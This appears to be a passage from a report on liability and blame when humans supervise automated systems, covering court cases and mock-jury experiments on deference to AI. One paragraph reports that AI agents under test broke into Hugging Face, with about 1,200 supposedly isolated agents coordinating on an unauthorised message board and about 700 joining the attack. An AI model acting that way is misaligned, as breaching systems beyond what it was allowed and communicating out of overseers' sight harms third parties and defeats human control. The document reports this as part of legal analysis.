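McGee's presence therefore took some $86 million off the compensation Tesla had to pay. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, and few private drivers could pay close to that much. In Florida, having a human at the controls can reduce what the manufacturer owes a victim even when the jury is angry with the manufacturer. The EU's new product liability rules would not allow this reduction.

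The same rule would matter to the school cook if she could sue the software's provider in a place that divides fault this way. Suppose she lost €5,000 and a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the officer who clicked "refuse". The provider would owe her about €1,670. The benefits office, as the officer's employer, would normally owe the officer's share, so the click would reduce the provider's liability but not the office's. Benavides' family could not recover McGee's share from an employer, because he was a private motorist.

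Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $130 million. They mainly argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A coalition of business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief on the same day, objecting to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

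### When nobody stood near the output

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the site with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

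In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

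The sum is tiny and the ruling binds no other court, but its reasoning weakens the argument for keeping the benefits officer involved so that the employer can be held vicariously liable. Rivers found the airline liable without relying on an employee's fault. He treated the false statement as the airline's own and its failure to check the chatbot as carelessness by the airline itself.

A regional court in Kiel, Germany, reasoned similarly in February 2024. A website that publishes company information had wrongly reported that a business faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. Software had attached an official notice to the wrong company, and no employee had checked the result. The court held the website's operator, who had chosen to publish through that software, directly responsible for the error. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search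 results, are a harder case because search engines have traditionally had more protection when they pass on what other people wrote. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused a doctors' association an injunction against an overview about a surgical procedure because it did not find the summary false as a whole. The court accepted, however, that false summaries could in principle be unlawful under competition law.

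In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). There was no equivalent of a safety driver to charge, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

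The main dispute is likely to be whether OpenAI could have foreseen what its agents would do. If it could not, the case would come close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. AB 316 allows a defendant to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that argument is difficult for a company that was running the test to find out what its agents could break into. No court has ruled on it yet.

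### Lawyers who signed without checking

When a chatbot makes up a precedent and a lawyer cites it in a court filing, the judge sanctions the lawyer. Nobody needs to work out why the chatbot made it up, because a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. One New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief, which cited six non-existent cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly because the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's output and had stood by the cases after the other side said it could not find them. He saw nothing improper in using an AI tool for assistance.

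In February 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming dealt with something closer to rubber-stamping. Lawyers suing Walmart had filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had used an AI tool $3,000 and revoked that lawyer's permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were on the motion had not read it. Their position was similar to the benefits officer's, but they had no eight-second target. The judge fined each of them $1,000.

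In June 2025, England's High Court considered two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges referred him to his regulator. They also warned that the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to prevent such failures, and that courts would ask in future whether they had.

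Sanctions have not stopped the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases worldwide by November 2025 and was growing by two or three a day. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, and in some the judge only gave a warning.

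These sanctions are hard to call a moral crumple zone, because the person who signs can look up a citation in a minute or two, has the training to understand it and usually decides how much work to take on. A junior lawyer whose firm sets billing targets and supplies the AI tool has less control, so in such cases it makes sense that the English court looked at managers too. The growing count is also a reason to doubt that liability produces careful review, since a steady stream of these reviewers skip an easy check even though they know they are personally liable.

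### Control and liability compared

The table arranges the cases by how much control the nearest human had, from the most to the least.

| Case | What the nearest human could do | Who was punished | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Look up every case before signing | The lawyer, occasionally with the firm | Mostly the lawyer |
| Tesla in Florida | Watch the road and brake | Tesla, through punitive damages now under appeal | Tesla for its 33%; the driver settled |
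| Uber in Arizona | Brake, if she had stayed attentive | The safety driver | Uber, by settlement |
| Air France 447 | Recover from the stall, with misleading warnings and little relevant training | Airbus and Air France, which both plan a further appeal | Air France owed compensation under the treaty |
| Three Mile Island | Shut off or restart pumps, without a direct reading of the water level | The plant's owner, over falsified tests | The owner's insurers |
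| Air Canada's chatbot | Nothing | Nobody | Air Canada |
| OpenAI's agents | Nothing at the moment of the attack | Undecided | Undecided |

Liability followed control fairly well when either a person or an organisation clearly controlled the risk. The lawyers could check the output and were held liable, and where no human was involved in the output, the tribunal held the company liable. The results were less consistent when a person and an organisation each controlled part of the risk. Florida jurors punished the company, while Arizona prosecutors charged the driver, although McGee, the Florida driver, arguably had more control over his car than Vasquez had over hers.

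The difference comes partly from who chose the defendant. People who sue for money look for someone who can pay, which in practice means a company or an insurer. Prosecutors look for conduct that a jury will recognise as a crime, and a driver looking at a phone is easier to prove guilty than a company with a weak safety culture. In 2022, California prosecutors likewise charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after a crash on Autopilot killed two people. NHPR describes it as probably the first felony case of its kind. Prosecutors can win convictions against companies too, as they did in Paris, but that took seventeen years and an appeal against an acquittal.

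Elish's claim therefore holds quite well for public blame and, in the United States, for criminal charges, but much less well for compensation. No operator with little control ended up paying the victims in any of these accidents. Making the operator pay would have done the victims little good, since Vasquez could hardly have compensated Herzberg's family. This counts against the view that the law keeps a human in the decision so that victims have someone to sue. The human's involvement mainly helped the defendants. It reduced Tesla's share of the damages by two-thirds and gave Airbus and Air France an argument that won them an acquittal.

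### What settlements and headlines leave out

No court divided the fault for Herzberg's death between Uber and Vasquez. Uber settled before a civil trial, and the settlement is secret, so the only judgment on the public record is the one against Vasquez. Anyone who read only the court records would conclude that the driver was the one at fault. The NTSB criticized Uber much more heavily in its report, but the agency does not assign legal fault, and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages.

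Tesla has settled many of the cases against it. In April 2024 it reached a confidential agreement with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, one day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the Florida trial, but within weeks of the verdict it settled two more lawsuits over fatal crashes in California, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. It settled others in June and September 2026.

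Leaving aside legal costs and publicity, rejecting the $60 million offer made financial sense only if Tesla put its chance of losing $243 million below about one in four. A company that has just lost such a case will put its chance of losing the next one higher, so the verdict probably helped later victims who settled before trial. They may have received large sums, but the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the presence of a driver reduced them.

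The cases that go to trial are not a fair sample either, since companies have most reason to fight the cases they expect to win. In 2023, jurors in Riverside, California, cleared Tesla over a crash that killed a driver named Micah Lee. Electrek leaves out this trial when it writes that Tesla lost badly the one time it let a fatal Autopilot or Full Self-Driving case reach a jury. Elish's examples are famous accidents that she chose as cautionary tales, and she did not claim to measure how often operators take the blame.

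News coverage is selective in a different way. Reporters write about a death or a judge's angry order, and the first explanation they hear often comes from the police or the company. When an operator notices a fault in time, there is no accident to report. Small losses like the cook's rarely make the news. Moffatt's did, but he had a screenshot of what the chatbot had told him, whereas the cook has a letter that carries the officer's name and doesn't mention the two payroll entries.

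## Surveys and mock-jury experiments on fairness and blame

If lawmakers require the officer because her presence makes automation acceptable, people should find the cook's refusal fairer when it has an officer's name on it. Researchers test such claims with vignettes, short invented cases that are identical except for a few details, such as who decides. Participants read versions chosen at random, so differences between the groups' answers come from those details. Researchers can also use vignettes to study whom people blame when a person and a machine both get something wrong.

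### Human judges and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, who seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He loses in every version. The stories also varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

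Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average, although the vignettes described both decision-makers as highly competent. The gap was not reliably larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. The gap was 0.58 points in a second experiment, which gave 5,086 people only the bail case.

In that experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, with about the same effect for the algorithm as for the human judge. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. People still cared who decided, because they rated a human judge who offered both as fairer than an algorithm that did the same. But they also rated the algorithm as fairer when it offered a hearing, even though Smith spoke only to a computer that transcribed his words. A letter that showed the cook her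 two wage entries and invited a reply might therefore add as much to the apparent fairness of the refusal as the officer's name does.

Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. The belief that a human judge was more accurate accounted for about 29% of the gap, and the belief that a human was more thorough for 27%. The sense that a human had understood Smith's perspective accounted for 12%, and Smith's chance to speak for only 2%. If these figures are right, the gap should shrink as people come to see machines as more accurate. But the estimates are reliable only if nothing else shaped both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings. For example, someone who already disliked the idea of a robot judge might have called it both inaccurate and unfair.

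### A human who decides after the machine

Many disputes over human input concern arrangements in which a machine advises and a person decides. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this arrangement with a conjoint experiment. In it, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices, each between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that an applicant would choose a system.

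| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection again on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
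| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued a human decision about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. An arrangement in which software screens applicants first and a recruiter chooses among the rest got about nine-tenths as much support as one in which a human decides every case. Yet the recruiter can't help anyone the software wrongly rejects, and no human sees those applications unless the employer also offers some kind of review. Some applicants may have missed this difference, or assumed that they would pass the screen.

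Applicants' preference for having a human involved did not grow when mistakes were more common, although it should have if they wanted the human mainly to correct mistakes. The human's advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal also stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a bad system. Applicants may also have read the stated error rate as the rate after the human had checked, which would leave the human nothing more to correct.

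These results count against the idea that people prefer human judges mainly because they think humans are more accurate, since the job seekers knew each system's error rate and still wanted a human. But they were choosing between employers rather than rating fairness, and they couldn't tell from the error rates how thoroughly anyone had considered them.

The human's exact role may matter. In an earlier lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues discuss, adding a supervising human did not change how fair people thought the process was. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result differed partly because their job seekers read that a human "decides". The benefits office could truthfully write that an officer decides every case. Nobody told the job seekers how long the human would spend, so Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether an eight-second review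 would have kept their support.

How an agency presents AI also affects people's reactions. In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants read about government tasks that officials handled alone or with help from AI. When the description stressed the benefits of AI, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but participants' sense of control fell.

The kind of task may matter too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms about equally fair at scheduling work, but algorithms less fair at hiring. Comparing the cook's wages with a limit is more like scheduling than hiring, so applicants might accept automation more readily for that task. But this is uncertain, because in Chen and colleagues' study the algorithm did no better in a dispute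 about a smudged lens than in a sentencing decision.

### Seeming legitimate and being legitimate

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, or whether people regard a decision as rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes administrative legitimacy itself as the state's "durable claim to govern through rules and reasons". An office can lack that claim even when its applicants are satisfied. The cook, for example, might think the refusal fair if she wrongly believed that the officer had read her payslips. People who distrust any computer might also doubt a decision even if the office has sound rules and explains them well.

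Chen and colleagues cite research which found that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, so perceived legitimacy matters in practice. But people also put up with procedures they don't consider legitimate. In Wang's experiment, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. The cook has even less choice than the job seekers, because no other office can give her the benefit.

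This evidence fits the political acceptability explanation well. A government can gain considerable public support by saying that a human decides, without spending anything on better decisions. The evidence doesn't show that lawmakers intended this, and the philosophical arguments for human authorship don't depend on survey findings. The same participants also wanted explanations and appeals, which an office can't provide just by adding an official's name to a letter.

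### Drivers, cars and overseers

A human whose involvement makes a system more acceptable may also take more of the blame when something goes wrong. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each a person or a machine, shared control. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

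A failure of oversight usually belongs in the second group, because the machine makes a mistake and the human fails to stop it, as in the school cook's case. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve carmakers. He suggested that regulators might have to correct for this. The Florida verdict partly supports his warning, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also punished Tesla.

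*Don't blame me* examined how responsible overseers themselves felt, rather than how other people judged them. Its 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone fly into ten critical situations. Six actions were listed, and an AI system let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

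Two options were therefore enough to make people feel responsible, and the benefits officer has two buttons to choose from. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which make an overseer appear responsible without letting her prevent harm. Participants with a single option felt less responsible, but they did not hold the company that developed the system more responsible.

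### Doctors who overrule the software

A doctor who reviews a machine's advice can cause harm by following it or by rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, recruited to match the national population, to imagine a malpractice case in which a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a cancer drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient suffers harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

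In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 by surveying 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the question to lay jurors. The table gives the average ratings.

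| What the doctor did | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

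In the 2020 version, the American participants gave more weight to whether the doctor agreed with the AI than to whether she followed ordinary medical practice. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended something else, a difference of 1.22 points. The AI's support also raised the score for the unusual dose by 1.22 points. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points.

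In practice, though, a doctor sees one recommendation and must accept or reject it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the 2020 participants still slightly preferred acceptance, while in the later samples the ratings of the two choices were statistically equivalent. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives a doctor good reason to follow the AI when it recommends the standard dose, but little reason to choose either way when it recommends an unusual one.

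Radiologists may face more blame when software detects something they miss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

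Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to regard AI as "magic". When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI overlooked abnormalities reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. But the harsher verdict against a radiologist who contradicted the AI may be reasonable. An alert is a warning that something may be wrong, and the law often treats ignoring a warning as careless. Without the AI, jurors had less reason to think she should have seen the bleed.

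### Does liability encourage deference?

These experiments support the worry that liability can push a reviewer to accept the machine's answer even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of harm if the doctor follows the software and an 8% chance if she overrules it, and every harm leads to a lawsuit. Suppose juries find her liable in half the cases where she followed the software and three-quarters of those where she overruled it, roughly as in the brain-bleed experiment. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is then 5% if she follows the software and 6% if she overrules it, although overruling it is safer for the patient. Overruling it would lower her own risk only if it cut the patient's chance of harm by more than a third.

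The officer could face the same incentive, because paying a claim despite a red bar records her disagreement with the software. Polish job-centre clerks described similar fears. However, the mock jurors judged doctors and might treat a benefits officer differently.

Other results suggest that careful checking can reduce liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment published in March 2026, gave 282 people a case in which AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist found no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the mock jurors held the radiologist at fault if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it twice. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors evidently blamed her less because of the second reading.

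Mock jurors do not treat all human decisions alike when they know how much checking the human did. This is the closest these studies come to showing what people would think of an eight-second review. An employer could respond by giving reviewers time for a second look, or by adding a second click that produces the same record with no more thought. AJMC (2026), a medical trade publication, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

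The car experiment also complicates the claim, because deferring to the machine is not a safe choice either. A driver who wrongly overrides a car that was doing well has made the only mistake and takes most of the blame, but a driver who fails to correct the car's mistake is also blamed more than the car. Skitka's students, too, followed the automation less blindly when they had to answer for their accuracy. Liability probably encourages deference most when a court can easily see that the reviewer departed from the machine's advice but not how carefully she checked it. Organisations can change both conditions by recording the reasons for approvals as well as overrides, and by showing jurors how often the machine is wrong.

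None of these experiments measured whether reviewers act on what jurors think. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their legal risk for each patient, and expect liability to influence them mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. In the accidents that reached the courts, operators with little control did not end up paying the victims. This suggests that employers may feel the financial pressure first, and they could respond by telling staff to follow the software.

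### Mock jurors and real juries

Participants in these studies read a short story and answer alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers attack the other side's experts and have to reach a verdict together. Tobia and colleagues point out that a real trial would probably include one expert in favour of following the AI and another against. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers negotiating settlements try to predict what a jury would do.

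The samples also differ from juries. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly because they failed questions about the story, but a court can't drop jurors who misunderstand the evidence. Including those people did not change the main results. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants. The German doctors in their study all came from four university hospitals and may know less about malpractice cases than court-appointed experts do.

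Most participants were Americans, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that data on perceived fairness come almost entirely from Western democracies. The German public reacted somewhat less strongly than Americans to whether a doctor followed the AI's advice. People who distrust their officials more than Americans or Germans do might prefer a machine, but these experiments can't test that.

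Attitudes may also change quickly. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans in 2020 rated accepting its advice 1.90 points higher than rejecting it. By 2023 the difference was 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had instead expected jurors to find following AI more reasonable as its use became common. The two surveys used separate samples, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the participants. As AI became more familiar, people may also have learned that it makes mistakes, which would fit the effect of telling jurors its error rate. If so, much more accurate systems could again make people less forgiving of anyone who overrules the AI.
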